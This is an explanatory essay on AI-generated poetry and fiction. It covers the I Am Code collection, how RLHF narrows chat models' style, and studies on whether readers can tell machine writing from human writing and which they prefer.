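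Morgenthau also raised the main objections himself. He suggested that the model might have been imitating an "evil robot", since its training text included descriptions of the robots that people pay to see. Lemoine, whom he interviewed, suggested that the model contained many possible voices and that the friends had helped one of them emerge. Morgenthau accepted that keeping the upbeat poems and feeding those back instead might have produced a different book by a different poet, but his hunch was that a cheerful voice would have been harder to bring out.

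He may be right about that, and it's the best part of the editors' case. If grim poems keep appearing under cheerful prompts, selection alone can't explain them. But a recurring theme is evidence that the model has a tendency when given certain kinds of prompts, which is far from showing that it has a self. If the friends had asked for poems by a lighthouse keeper about his life, they would probably have got loneliness, fog and the sea night after night, and nobody would have concluded that the lighthouse keeper existed.

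### Ten thousand poems and a book

A second difficulty is the number of outputs from which poems are selected. Suppose, for illustration, that one poem in a hundred is striking. Ten thousand poems would then include about a hundred striking ones, enough to fill a book of 87. Every poem in that book would be striking, even though 99% of what the model wrote was not. Someone who ran the same model 87 times and kept everything would expect about one striking poem and would have a 42% chance of getting none.

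If half the outputs were striking, the editors would have five thousand to choose from, and the book might look much the same. A reader therefore can't tell from the book which of these two models wrote it. Rich's estimate for the early poems falls in between. If ten per cent of 10,000 poems were not boring, repetitive or plagiarized, the editors had a thousand usable poems and printed fewer than one in eleven of them.

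Selection can also make a collection seem to have a single personality. If one poem in a hundred is strikingly bitter and another one in a hundred is strikingly tender, an editor could use the same output to compile what reads like the autobiography of a bitter author or of a tender one. Either would seem consistent. Selection doesn't make the good poems any worse, and they are still fair evidence of what the model could write.

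### Joey Connolly's reply

*Todo* (2024), an essay by the poet Joey Connolly in PN Review, is the harshest reading of the book and one of the most attentive. Connolly finds no self in the book. In one poem the speaker is a machine that has feelings, and a little later it "cannot" know or feel. He thinks the title and editorial matter suggest a coherent sensibility that the poems don't have. He calls the book a "statistically precise replication of humanity's statistically baseless conjecture" about how an AI might write.

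He illustrates the error with a programmers' joke. A journalist asks a programmer about AI, and she types a one-line program that prints "I am sentient". When she runs it, the journalist says "Oh my God."

The joke is a little unfair, because the programmer typed the full sentence, while the friends did not type "my creator is dead". They typed that a poem by an AI about its feelings came next. Connolly mentions a more nuanced argument, that the editors misread the results of their own prompting, but he leaves out the technical details for his poetry readers. The feedback method and the 10,000 poems account for much of what he left out. The prompt named the speaker, the favorites set its mood, and the editors kept the poems that suited it, though some contradictions got through.

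Connolly also judges the poems as verse. In "Electronic Flower", three lines set up a firm seven-syllable beat, ending with "Once I thought I was a star", and then the fourth, "Reviewing its own set of laws", breaks both the rhythm and the register. Anyone can check this specific fault, which makes it better evidence than his general theory that a language model must produce the average of all the amateur poetry online. But a prompt steers a model toward particular kinds of writing, which is how the friends got a poem in the style of Larkin. Connolly also reckons that a model would need thirty million volumes of good contemporary poetry to write it to a teenager's standard, which assumes that the model learns nothing about poems from any other kind of text.

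The reader who signs as tamaranth held a milder version of the same view. Tamaranth found some of the poems quite good and some amusingly bad, but thought it was "hard to get a sense of any personality". OpenAI had discontinued code-davinci-002 in March 2023, except for researchers whose applications it approved, so most people who bought the book that August could not run the prompts themselves to see what an ordinary poem looked like.

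## Why did chat models write blander verse, and how did opinion change?

By the time OpenAI withdrew code-davinci-002 in March 2023, most people who wanted a poem from a language model used ChatGPT, the chat model OpenAI had released the previous November. ChatGPT's poems were much tidier than the ones in *I Am Code*, usually with rhymed four-line stanzas and an uplifting ending. Few readers called them disturbing, and at least one critic found them reassuring.

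### How ratings narrow a model's range

To train a chat model, developers show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better. They use many of these choices to train a second program, a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate any new answer. Then they adjust the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

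A base model learns to produce different kinds of text in roughly the proportions in which people wrote them. According to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), RLHF instead pushes the model to give high-scoring answers with high probability, regardless of how common they were in the original training text. Researchers call the resulting loss of variety mode collapse.

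A small preference among raters can greatly change what a model writes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a base model rhymes half its poems, and that raters prefer a rhymed poem to an unrhymed one 60% of the time. Developers normally add a penalty, of strength β, for drifting from the base model. If training reaches its mathematical optimum, the odds of a rhymed poem equal the base model's odds multiplied by the raters' odds to the power 1/β. The raters' odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. With β at 1, the trained model rhymes 60% of its poems, matching the raters' preference. With β at 0.1, the odds are 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1, and it rhymes 98% of them. The exponent acts like a very low sampling temperature, except that training has built it into the model.

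*Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that, without any penalty, a model that gave only the top-scoring answer would be optimal. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) similarly notes that even when people barely care which of two synonyms a sentence uses, the optimal model picks the same one nearly every time.

The poems became conventional as well as alike, partly because raters tend to favor wording that is already likely under a base model, even when the answers are equally correct. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports this "typicality bias", but also reports that collapse isn't inevitable and that some models are too varied. In English verse, the typical choice is probably a rhymed quatrain. A rater with only a minute can see at once that a poem rhymes and stays on its subject, but needs longer to judge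 whether an odd line is good.

### A poem Wallace Stevens never wrote

OpenAI's GPT-3 paper of May 2020 included a small poetry demonstration. The prompt contained C. P. Cavafy's "The City" and John Ashbery's "Some Trees", followed by the title "Shadows on the Way" and the name of the American modernist Wallace Stevens, who wrote no poem with that title. GPT-3 wrote one in unrhymed lines about a small town where an old man's wife "fades in his house". In 2024 a critic in the magazine Public Seminar wrote that the poem had unsettled people because it was "unpolished in an organic way", like a human poet's first draft.

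The critic then gave the same prompt to GPT-4 through ChatGPT. GPT-4 returned a paragraph on Cavafy's poem, another on Ashbery's, and a note that the user hadn't provided the text of the third. Two older models that OpenAI had not trained for conversation did write poems. The smaller one, babbage-002, produced eight lines starting "The flowers of the hedge are one / And one and the same". The larger one, davinci-002, produced 29 strange lines ending with "the lack of the poem". The critic found both poems awkward in places but occasionally playful.

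Next the critic asked GPT-4 directly for an original poem in the style of Stevens with the same title. It wrote nine quatrains. Most of them rhyme, and eight end with the words "on the way". The last quatrain begins "In Stevens' manner, vague and vast". In a longer prompt, the critic ruled out fixed rhyme schemes and asked for a modernist sensibility. The new poem didn't rhyme, but it contained the phrases "a modernist motif" and "a modernist's canvas". When the critic asked for the style of T. S. Eliot instead, little changed except for some added urban vocabulary. The critic reported much the same results from Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude 3.

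The critic blames the industry's pursuit of reliable answers. Companies want a model to name the capital of Spain correctly every time, and the critic thinks their training has turned "what a poem looks like" into the same sort of fixed fact. That may be part of it, but training on people's ratings would narrow a model's poems even if nobody cared about facts.

The trial isn't quite a fair comparison, because the older models' prompts included two fine poems, while GPT-4 wrote its quatrains without any. A better test would have given GPT-4 the Cavafy and the Ashbery and clearly asked it to add a third poem. The essay also doesn't say how many attempts the older models needed.

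*On the power of special-purpose GPT models*, by Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues, had described the same problem with imitation a year earlier. It reported that GPT-3.5 could tell a coherent story in verse, but that its poems always seemed to be in one plain style, even when the researchers asked for Walt Whitman's. They got much closer to Whitman by training GPT-3 further on 300 of his poems, so such models could learn a different style.

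### Counting the quatrains

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?*, Walsh, Preus and Gronski (2024) studied 5,760 poems, half from GPT-3.5 and half from GPT-4, instead of relying on a single trial. They asked the models for poems in 24 forms and styles on about 40 subjects, then compared the results with about 3,700 poems from the websites of the Poetry Foundation and the Academy of American Poets.

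| Feature | Human poems | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanzas that are quatrains | 17% | 67% | 60% |
| Poems with at least one end rhyme | 65% | 90% | 90% |
| Average share of lines that rhyme | 29% | 64% | 65% |
| Poems mainly in iambic metre (hand-checked sample) | just under 40% | almost 74% | about 53% |

The models' vocabulary was also narrow. Three quarters of GPT-4's poems contained "echo" or "whisper", and 87% of GPT-3.5's contained at least one of "embrace", "grace", "dance" and "dreams". Both models used "we" more and "I" less than the human poets did. When asked for a limerick on social commentary, GPT-4 wrote five quatrains, one of which rhymes "Russian bots to kitty memes" with "Nothing's truly as it seems".

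GPT-4 also followed poetic form more strictly than people do. All but a few of its sonnets had exactly 14 lines, while some human sonnets broke that rule on purpose. One by Bino A. Realuyo ends with a line that refers to itself as "the fifteenth line of a sonnet".

These counts confirm the critic's impression of sameness, but they don't show that training on ratings caused it, because the study included no base model. The choice of prompts also matters, because many of the subjects were holidays and occasions such as weddings, which invite greeting-card verse. The surplus of "we" remained, however, when the researchers removed those subjects. In related experiments, Walsh and colleagues found that naming a particular author in the prompt seemed to produce more complex poems.

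### From doggerel to slop

Early users of ChatGPT mostly enjoyed its doggerel. Vice's *ChatGPT Is Pretty Bad At Poetry, According To Poets* reported in 2023 that they had shared odes to hot dogs, sneakers and real estate tax, and gathered several poets' opinions. Walt Hunter, who chairs the English department at Case Western Reserve University, found the poems "amusing, sort of entertaining, and also terrible". Vice had ChatGPT write a poem from the idea behind one of Hunter's own, and the result kept repeating the words "childhood" and "loss". Hunter rather liked the phrase "like a forgotten moss", but suspected that ChatGPT had chosen "moss" because it rhymed with "loss".

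Courtney Stoddart, an Edinburgh poet who writes about racism, called ChatGPT's attempt at the subject "utterly flat". When asked whether poets would turn to ChatGPT for help, Malika Booker replied "Hell to the no". Matthew Zapruder predicted that teaching computers to write poems would lead to computers "crying in cafes".

Greta Stoddart, who had recently helped judge Britain's National Poetry Competition, compared ChatGPT's version of one of her poems to a Hallmark card. Yet after reading 12,000 entries, she doubted she could have reliably picked out any written by AI. Many of the human entries shared the same themes and styles. Her verdict is the most useful because the other poets knew they were judging a machine and compared its work with their own rather than with the average competition entry.

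In *A Portrait of the Artist as a Neural Network*, Cecile Bester recalls fearing what she might find when she gave ChatGPT the first verse of Sylvia Plath's "Morning Song" and asked for four lines in the same style. The answer began "The mirror reflects my weary face, / A mask of sorrow I cannot replace". She was relieved that it was terrible, though she expected the relief to be temporary. She was already more worried about quantity than quality, since hundreds of books by ChatGPT had appeared on Amazon.

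People came to call this flood "slop", meaning machine-made text or images that nobody asked for. Slop gets in people's way, unlike doggerel, which is bad verse that someone can still enjoy. The complaint is close to OpenAI's 2019 fear of text produced cheaply in bulk. By 2026 the word had become a broader insult that could apply even to writing someone had wanted. In May a newsletter, *LLMs Are Revealing How Low the Bar Is*, used "AI slop" for a story that had just won a regional literary prize and that the newsletter's writer believed was machine-written.

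Some people missed the older, odder models. Longreads' *Why Does A.I. Write Like That?* (2025) excerpts a writer's account of trying to write a novel with one. The model's chapter titles included "The Wetness of the Potatoes" and "New and Ugly Injuries to the Brain", and the writer could briefly imagine that machine text "might actually be a lot of fun".

### Sam Altman's story about grief

On 11 March 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted a story of about 1,200 words on X. He wrote that it came from an unreleased model that was "good at creative writing" and that this was the first time he had been "really struck" by something AI had written. The prompt was "Please write a metafictional literary short story about AI and grief." Metafiction is fiction that draws attention to its own making.

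The narrator is an AI. A woman called Mila, who has lost a man called Kai, gives it his messages so that it can answer as he would have. Her visits become rarer and then stop. The narrator repeatedly interrupts the story to discuss its instructions, and concludes that its grief, if it has any, is that it cannot keep a loss.

The Guardian published the story with an essay by the novelist Jeanette Winterson, *OpenAI's short story is beautiful* (2025). She prefers to call AI "alternative intelligence", and argues that its capacity to be "other" is what humanity needs. She also wants technology companies to pay the artists whose work they train on. The journalist Ingram quotes her main claims about the story in *Can OpenAI do creative writing?* Winterson thinks machines can be "taught what feeling feels like", and she finds beauty in the story's "understanding of its lack of understanding". Ingram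 himself thought the story was pretty good. Another technology writer went further in TechRadar's *ChatGPT just wrote the most beautiful short story*, whose headline continues "and I wonder what I'm even doing here".

Dave Eggers called the story "pastiche garbage". The novelist Lincoln Michel made a more careful case against it in Counter Craft's *MFA vs. LLM*, reading it as he would a student's work. He thought the premise was fine and liked a passage in which engineers trim the narrator's memory. His main objection was that nothing develops. The story repeats its one idea in new metaphors and never makes clear whether Kai died or just left. The first sentence also gives away the "twist" announced near the end, that somebody typed a prompt.

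Michel also showed that the admired sentences stop making sense on a second reading. A blinking cursor is "the small anxious pulse of a heart at rest", but a heart at rest isn't anxious. Another passage describes the story in terms of nails, a spell, scaffolding and dyed cloth within a few lines. Anyone can check these faults on the page, and Michel would object to them in a human writer too, though Winterson's admirers could answer that literary prose often departs from literal sense. He noticed that people praised single lines and hardly ever the story, and that Winterson had little to say about its contents.

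In The Drift's *Close reading ChatGPT's "metafiction"*, Max Norman noticed that the narrator quotes an instruction, "above all, be original", that isn't in the prompt. He also noticed that "a democracy of ghosts", a phrase Ingram had singled out for praise, comes from Vladimir Nabokov's novel *Pnin*. Norman called the story "dead on arrival", partly because the model can't care about Mila. Jefferson made the same objection in 1949, and it would apply equally to a perfect story. Santiago Cortes, in *Sam Altman's AI Short Story, Reviewed*, read the narrator's self-pity as a desperate wish to be liked, and attributed the same wish to Altman.

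Altman's prompt helped the model a good deal. Michel pointed out that readers expect a machine narrator to sound like a machine, and that metafiction lets it talk about ideas instead of building scenes. *I Am Code* had used a similar approach, with prompts asking for poems by an AI about its desires. Altman also didn't say in his post how many stories he read before choosing this one. Scale AI, which supplies training data, looked at how leading models handled the same prompt and warned that without more complex instructions they "default to common paths".

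Michel admitted that he might not have recognized the story as a machine's, and guessed that he would have taken it for an undergraduate's. A commenter on his essay found the story "creepier" than the laughable attempts of earlier models because it came closer to working. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s short story about grief has critics in floods of tears* (2025) argued that both camps had missed the point, and that machine stories call for "a new type of literacy". It would have helped readers of this story to know what the same model wrote when it wasn't asked for something sad.

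### Elias and the lighthouse

In fiction, the narrowing was still easy to find in 2026. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) collected 20,000 stories from four small models then current: GPT-5.4-Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and the open model OLMo. The prompts were five variations on "Write a story". More than half the stories mentioned a lighthouse, and over a quarter had a character called Elias. Claude gave 56% of its stories the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". At least one of eleven words, including "keeper", "Mara", "Elara" and "clockmaker", appeared in 88.3% of the stories.

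"Elias" was about 900 times as frequent in the machine stories as in 2,700 recent novels. OLMo's training data is public, so Hamilton and Mimno could look there for the source. They checked the roughly 79,000 stories in the data that developers use to turn a base model into an assistant, and found that only about 4% contained any of the eleven words. The share rose at each stage, from 3% in the examples that the model learned to imitate, to 8% in the data on preferred answers, to 11% in the final reinforcement stage.

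A slight lean in the preference data therefore became a near-uniform habit, much as one would expect from the arithmetic of ratings. The researchers suspect that safety played a part, because many of the other stories involved copyrighted characters or adult content, while a story about a lighthouse keeper is unlikely to offend anyone. They present this as speculation, and they didn't retrain the model without the lighthouse stories to see whether Elias disappeared.

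A bare request gives a model little guidance, but detailed prompts don't remove every habit. A project called StoryScope turned 10,272 human stories into prompts for five models, including GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers then compared narrative features, such as the number of subplots, and found traits that distinguish machine stories from human ones. A detection study can't fully support the headline of 404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad*, because a program could probably recognise Emily Dickinson's poems by their dashes, and a distinctive trait like that is not necessarily a fault.

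Some critics think the problem is permanent. In June 2026 Adam Kirsch wrote in The Atlantic that AI writing "never challenges the way we think or see", even on request. He argued that people can find new uses for language because they have experience of reality to draw on (quoted in Currier, 2026). Fogarty (2026), in *Is AI getting worse at writing?*, reported in November that the startup investor Y Combinator thinks the writing is declining. The academic journal *Dædalus* printed a machine-generated story with an invented author in its fall 2026 issue. Its guest editors granted that AI can imitate voice, feeling and "even surprise", but added that "generation is not imagination". D'Ammassa (2026), in *Galaxy-brain ass-backward literary quackery*, was unconvinced by the experiment.

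The sameness is a default, and a prompt can move a model away from it, so "never" is too strong. *LLMs and Literature* gives the example of a story about a vacuum cleaner becoming sentient, written in a mix of the styles of Thomas Pynchon, Harlan Ellison and H. P. Lovecraft. The model's first sentence compares the machine's first thought to "a pale worm disturbed in its cosmic soil". The sentence is overwritten but not bland. Further training on one author's books can change the default more thoroughly.

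There is less recent evidence on verse. In *The Digital Muse*, Sawicki (2025) had AI judges compare human poems with poems by models up to GPT-4o. The judges rated the machine poems as equal to or better than some categories of human work, though he cautions that the judges may simply have liked machine-like qualities. So the rhymed quatrains of 2023 and 2024 are a poor guide to what models can write now. In fiction, the models of early 2026 still wrote much the same story when given a short, plain request, but newer models have come out since.

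Readers have meanwhile learned to treat habits like these as evidence of a machine, which is risky because people write this way too. Ghosal (2026) argues in *The Melodrama of AI Authorship* that some supposed signs of AI are ordinary features of postcolonial melodrama, and that mistaking one for the other shows a cultural bias. Readers may also be less observant than they think. Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2 December 2026) reported on a new study suggesting that people aren't particularly good at telling human fiction from AI fiction.

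## Can readers tell machine writing from human writing, and which do they prefer?

The best-known study of this question is Porter and Machery's *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, published in *Scientific Reports* in November 2024. It reported that people reading blind, without being told whether a person or a machine wrote each poem, did slightly worse than chance at identifying ChatGPT's poems and rated them above poems by famous poets. The study used ChatGPT 3.5, which is now very old, and most of its readers knew little about poetry. Other researchers have since tried newer models and better-read judges, and found that the answer depends a good deal on who is reading and what the model had to work from.

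### One hundred poems

Porter and Machery chose ten English-language poets. The earliest is Geoffrey Chaucer, and Dorothea Lasky is the only one still living. The other eight are William Shakespeare, Lord Byron, the seventeenth-century satirist Samuel Butler, Emily Dickinson, Walt Whitman, Sylvia Plath, Allen Ginsberg and T. S. Eliot. Porter and Machery took five poems by each from an online database, skipping each poet's ten most popular poems and anything of 30 lines or more. Then they asked ChatGPT to "Write a short poem in the style of" each poet and kept the first five results for each.

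Porter and Machery used the first five poems the model produced, so nobody had picked out the best. *I Am Code*, by contrast, contains 87 poems that its editors chose after reading thousands. In an earlier experiment that Porter and Machery cite, by Köbis and Mossink (2021), readers couldn't tell GPT-2's poems from human ones when a person had picked the best, but could when the poems were chosen at random.

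The first experiment had 1,634 participants in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant was assigned one poet at random, read that poet's five real poems and the five imitations in mixed order, and said whether a human or an AI had written each one. Of the 16,340 judgments, 46.6% were correct.

### How a score falls below 50%

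It seems odd that people could do worse than a coin. Half the poems were human and half were ChatGPT's, so the overall accuracy is the average of two success rates. Let h be the share of human poems that readers call human, and m the share of machine poems that they call human. Readers are then right about a share h of the human poems and a share 1 − m of the machine poems, which gives:

accuracy = (h + 1 − m) / 2 = 50% − (m − h) / 2

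Someone who guesses at random scores 50% on average, and someone who calls every poem human scores exactly 50%. To score lower, readers have to call machine poems human more often than they call human poems human. A score of 46.6% is 3.4 points below 50%, so the difference between those two rates must have been twice that, or 6.8 points.

Suppose readers judge 100 human poems and 100 machine poems, and label 48 of the human poems and 55 of the machine poems as human. They are right about 48 human poems and 45 machine poems, or 93 out of 200 (46.5%). The 48 and 55 are invented, since the accuracy figure determines only the difference between them.

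The effect is real but small. Out of more than sixteen thousand answers, participants got about 560 fewer right than would be expected from coin tosses. They also hardly agreed with each other, scoring 0.005 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. So they were mostly guessing, with a slight shared tendency to answer wrongly. This tendency was clearest at the extremes. People had written all five of the poems that participants least often called human, and ChatGPT had written four of the five that they most often called human. Participants who felt more confident did slightly worse.

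### Why people liked the imitations

For the second experiment, Porter and Machery gave 696 new participants the same ten poems, one for each poet. Five were real and five were imitations. Participants rated fourteen qualities of each poem on seven-point scales: its overall quality, imagery, rhythm and sound; how well it conveyed a theme and a mood; and how beautiful, inspiring, lyrical, meaningful, moving, original, profound and witty it was. The researchers told one group that human poets had written all ten poems, a second group that AI had written them all, and a third group nothing about who wrote them.

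ChatGPT's poems averaged about one point higher for overall quality, and each of the five beat each of the five human poems. They led on thirteen of the fourteen qualities, by most on rhythm. Originality was the exception, with no clear difference either way. The label had its own effect: people who thought AI had written the poems rated them about 0.8 points lower than people who thought poets had, whoever the real author was. (Other researchers reanalyzed these data in 2026.)

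The third group also guessed who had written each poem, and they too called the machine poems human more often than the human ones. That tendency disappeared when Porter and Machery adjusted for how highly each person had rated each poem. They concluded that readers were misinterpreting their own taste. In their account, people expect to like human poems better, so when they enjoy ChatGPT's plain poems, which they find easier to follow, they infer that a person wrote them. When a poem is difficult, they think a machine wrote it and failed to make sense.

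Participants' explanations fit this account. In the first experiment, they used some version of "doesn't make sense" 144 times about human poems and 29 times about ChatGPT's. One of the human poems in the second experiment, Eliot's "The Boston Evening Transcript", compares a newspaper's readers to a field of corn and mentions the French moralist La Rochefoucauld, while the imitation of Plath is about sadness.

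This explanation is persuasive, but the adjustment for ratings was an exploratory analysis, and the cause could partly run the other way. Readers who already suspect that a person wrote a poem may rate it higher, as people did when a label told them so.

### Ernest Davis reads the poems

Davis (2024), a computer scientist at New York University, read all the poems and published a reply, *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, eight days after the first press reports. He thought Porter and Machery had mostly interpreted their results carefully, but he objected to their title and to their phrase "more human than human". He urged anyone impressed by the headlines to download the poems.

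One of the fifty imitations was the opening of the *Canterbury Tales* with a few lines missing. Of the other 49, Davis counted 47 in a meter that alternates stressed and unstressed syllables. Forty-two were in four-line stanzas, five were Shakespearean sonnets and two were single couplets. All but six used the most basic rhyme schemes, in which neighboring or alternate lines rhyme. All five imitations of Whitman and all five of Ginsberg rhymed, though both poets are famous for long unrhymed lines. Davis found no literary or historical allusions and almost no phrases that struck him as original. He compared the imitator to an untalented poet who had read only a one-sentence summary of each author.

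One of the Dickinson imitations can be set beside the poem it borrows from. It starts "A bird came down the walk, / And hopped along the grass." The first line is Dickinson's own, which Davis's list of copied openings misses. In her poem, the bird doesn't know that anyone is watching:

> He bit an Angle Worm in halves
> And ate the fellow, raw

The speaker in ChatGPT's imitation of Dickinson watched the bird "with a gentle talk" and "felt the world amass". Dickinson's own lines are easy to understand and also a bit shocking, because she calls the worm a "fellow", as if it were a person, just as the bird swallows it. The only thing to notice in the imitation is that "amass" rhymes with "grass". An imitation of Ginsberg calls art a beacon of hope "That helps us to cope and to cope."

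Davis then proposed a rule that attributes a poem to ChatGPT if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas with one of the two basic rhyme schemes. The rule correctly classifies about 88% of the ChatGPT poems and about 88% of the human ones, though he wrote it after seeing the poems, which inflates its score. It misclassifies all five of Shakespeare's sonnets as ChatGPT's. When he tried it on an Oxford anthology of 702 poems, all by people, it classified 85% correctly. Even so, it does far better than the participants did. The form of the poems was therefore evidence of who wrote them, and Walsh and colleagues had counted the same habits in thousands of other ChatGPT poems.

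The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Davis shows that the poems are easy to tell apart for readers who know what to look for, which Porter and Machery show most people don't. Davis thought that participants would have scored very high if they had first seen five labelled examples of each kind, though he doubted that the experiment was worth running. It would be quite useful, because it would separate people who can't notice the difference from people who notice it and draw the wrong conclusion. The score below 50% suggests that at least some participants were in the second group.

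### Who was judging whom

Just over 90% of the participants in the first experiment read poetry a few times a year or less, and two thirds were not at all familiar with their assigned poet. Some read Chaucer in Middle English. Davis pointed out that most of these poets weren't writing for a mass audience, and that Robert Frost, Rudyard Kipling or Dorothy Parker might have done better against ChatGPT.

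Davis also recalled a much older blind reading. In *Practical Criticism* (1929), I. A. Richards described giving his literature students thirteen poems without the authors' names. Davis quotes a summary by George Orwell, who was startled that some of the students praised "spurious bombast" by Alfred Noyes and sneered at a sonnet by John Donne. Readers are much less confident about what is good when they don't know who wrote it, and this is unlikely to happen only with ChatGPT.

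Porter and Machery found that experience with poetry didn't improve accuracy unless people had seen the poems before. But only about 160 of their participants read poetry more than a few times a year, and there is no reason to think that many of those were experts. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who also has a master's degree in experimental poetics, took an online quiz made from the study's poems and got every answer right with little effort. She argued that expert taste often rewards poems that defy expectations, so a machine's poems can be recognizable to experts and still be more likeable to everyone else. One person who replied to her scored eight out of ten and had wrongly marked the most subversive poem as AI, thinking a machine was trying to be confusing. Two self-selected people prove little, but the second made the mistake that Porter and Machery describe.

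These criticisms don't overturn the finding about readers. Davis accepted the study's explanation of why people liked the imitations, and said that preferring a cheerful, shallow poem may be perfectly reasonable. The economics blog Marginal Revolution went further, doubting that complaints about "the poor quality of human taste" weaken the result much. That's right if the question is how the public will respond to a poem in a newspaper, but the result doesn't help decide whether ChatGPT wrote good poems, and Davis's evidence that it didn't is strong.

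### "People can't tell AI from Shakespeare"

Porter and Machery's abstract refers to "non-expert readers". The journal's press release, posted by Nature Asia, begins with "Readers are unable to reliably differentiate" the two kinds of poem and doesn't mention expertise. Later coverage mostly omitted the qualification too. PsyPost used "people" in its headline. Davis quotes The Washington Post's "ChatGPT is a poet. A new study shows people prefer its verses" and Forbes's "People Can't Tell AI From Shakespeare". Smithsonian Magazine asked "ChatGPT or Shakespeare?", though its article said more cautiously that chatbots can fool "many human readers". Pitt Magazine's *If ChatGPT wrote this poem, would you like it more?* (2025) did specify that the readers weren't literary experts, but misattributed the study to *Nature*, a far more prestigious journal from the same publisher.

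Shakespeare was an especially misleading choice for a headline. Only about a tenth of the participants in the first experiment judged his poems. The second experiment, which measured preference, used one poem for each poet, either real or imitated, so nobody in it could have rated a Shakespeare sonnet against ChatGPT's attempt at one. The reported preference for ChatGPT comes from comparing imitations of some poets, such as Plath, Whitman and Byron, with real poems by others, such as Eliot. If the real poems came from the more difficult poets, that alone would have widened the gap.

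PsyPost's article added its own caution that ChatGPT was imitating famous poets, so its poems probably resembled theirs closely. Davis's count suggests that they hardly did. The headlines also left out how small the first effect was. It would have been more accurate to say that people were guessing, and were wrong slightly more often than right.

### Giving the model more to imitate

In these experiments, ChatGPT was given only a poet's name. *The Pen and the Processor* (Béchard, 2025), a novelist's master's thesis at Harvard, gave a newer model, GPT-4, more information. Béchard chose twenty poems of roughly sonnet length from the late eighteenth to the early twentieth century, half by women and half by men, and had GPT-4 write a counterpart to each under three conditions. In the first, it saw the original and imitated it. In the second, it worked from a detailed description of the poem that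 it had written in a separate conversation. In the third, it got only the subject, in six words or fewer, and an approximate length.

Participants saw each human poem next to one machine version and chose the one they thought AI had written. Béchard moved the stanza breaks in GPT-4's versions to match the originals, because GPT-4 usually wrote four-line stanzas, which could have helped participants identify its poems.

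| What the model worked from | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, the original poem | 45.6% |
| GPT-4, a detailed description | 57.9% |
| GPT-4, a few words on the subject | 59.2% |
| GPT-2, almost no guidance | 69.3% |

Two openings show what participants could base their judgments on. Mary Coleridge's "The Deserted House" has "no smoke in the chimney", and rain that "beats on the floor". Given only the subject, GPT-4 wrote that the house "stands alone in despair" while a ghost "whispers in the dusty air". Coleridge never says in these lines that the house is abandoned or sad, and a reader infers this from the rain coming in. GPT-4 states the subject it was given and names the feeling. When it could see the original, it had an example of how to leave things unstated.

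The first condition made the test easier for GPT-4, because it could reuse the human poet's images, structure and even some words. Béchard also suspected that GPT-4's versions seemed more human to some people because they seemed more contemporary than the originals. The 40 participants gave about 500 answers, and the result was only about twenty answers away from an even split, though it leaned the same way as Porter and Machery's.

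In Béchard's control test, where the machine poems came from a web page that strings poetic words together at random, participants still got a third of the answers wrong. Either some of them weren't trying very hard, or they expected human poetry to be nonsense. People who called themselves experts in English did best at spotting the poems GPT-4 wrote with the least guidance, but Béchard warns that the sample was small and that participants decided for themselves what "expert" meant.

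In another version of the test, GPT-4 replaced only the last four lines of each poem. When people saw the two endings side by side, they picked the wrong one 54% of the time. When they saw one poem on its own, as a magazine reader would, their accuracy was at chance, whatever their education or reading habits.

### Trained writers as judges

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) tested literary prose on far better-qualified readers. The study recruited 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programs in creative writing. They imitated 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood, in passages of up to 450 words. For each author, the writers got twenty sample excerpts, a description of the style and a detailed account of what should happen in the passage. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet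 and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions.

In a second condition, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further on a narrow set of texts to make a separate version for each of 30 living authors. They bought each author's complete works as e-books and cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words. GPT-4o described what happened in each passage, and the new version learned to produce the original passage from that description. The researchers excluded from this training the passages that the writers were imitating, and checked that the models weren't simply reproducing text from the books.

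The 28 writers and 516 college-educated people from Prolific then judged pairs of passages blind. The writers never judged their own work. Each judge chose the better-written passage and, after seeing the original author's passage, the one closer in style to it.

On style, the trained writers preferred the fine-tuned model's passage in about 74% of comparisons, or about 2.85 wins for every loss. The published result is an odds ratio of 8.16, which can be misread as eight wins for every loss. This ratio divides the odds that the AI passage won by the odds that the human one did. In a choice between two passages, the second odds are the reciprocal of the first, so the ratio is the square of the AI passage's odds, and 2.85 squared is about 8.1. The table's figures are approximate because they were all converted back from odds ratios in this way.

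| Judges and question | Prompted models won | Fine-tuned GPT-4o won |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, style | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers, quality | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers, quality | 57% | 70% |

When the models worked only from a prompt, the trained writers chose the human passage nearly three times out of four, while the general readers slightly preferred the machine's prose. After the models were fine-tuned, both groups preferred the machine's prose, the trained writers by a smaller margin.

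The general readers barely agreed with one another about quality, much as Porter and Machery's participants barely agreed about authorship. The general readers' 57% is an average over people with very different tastes. The trained writers agreed with one another moderately well.

Chakrabarty and colleagues also ran the passages through an AI detector, software that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. It flagged 97% of the prompted passages, 3% of the fine-tuned ones, and none of the human ones. Passages with a higher estimated likelihood of being machine-written also did worse with the trained writers, and clichés explained part of this. These writers seem to have recognized and disliked the default style of a chat model, and fine-tuning seems to have removed most of what they recognized.

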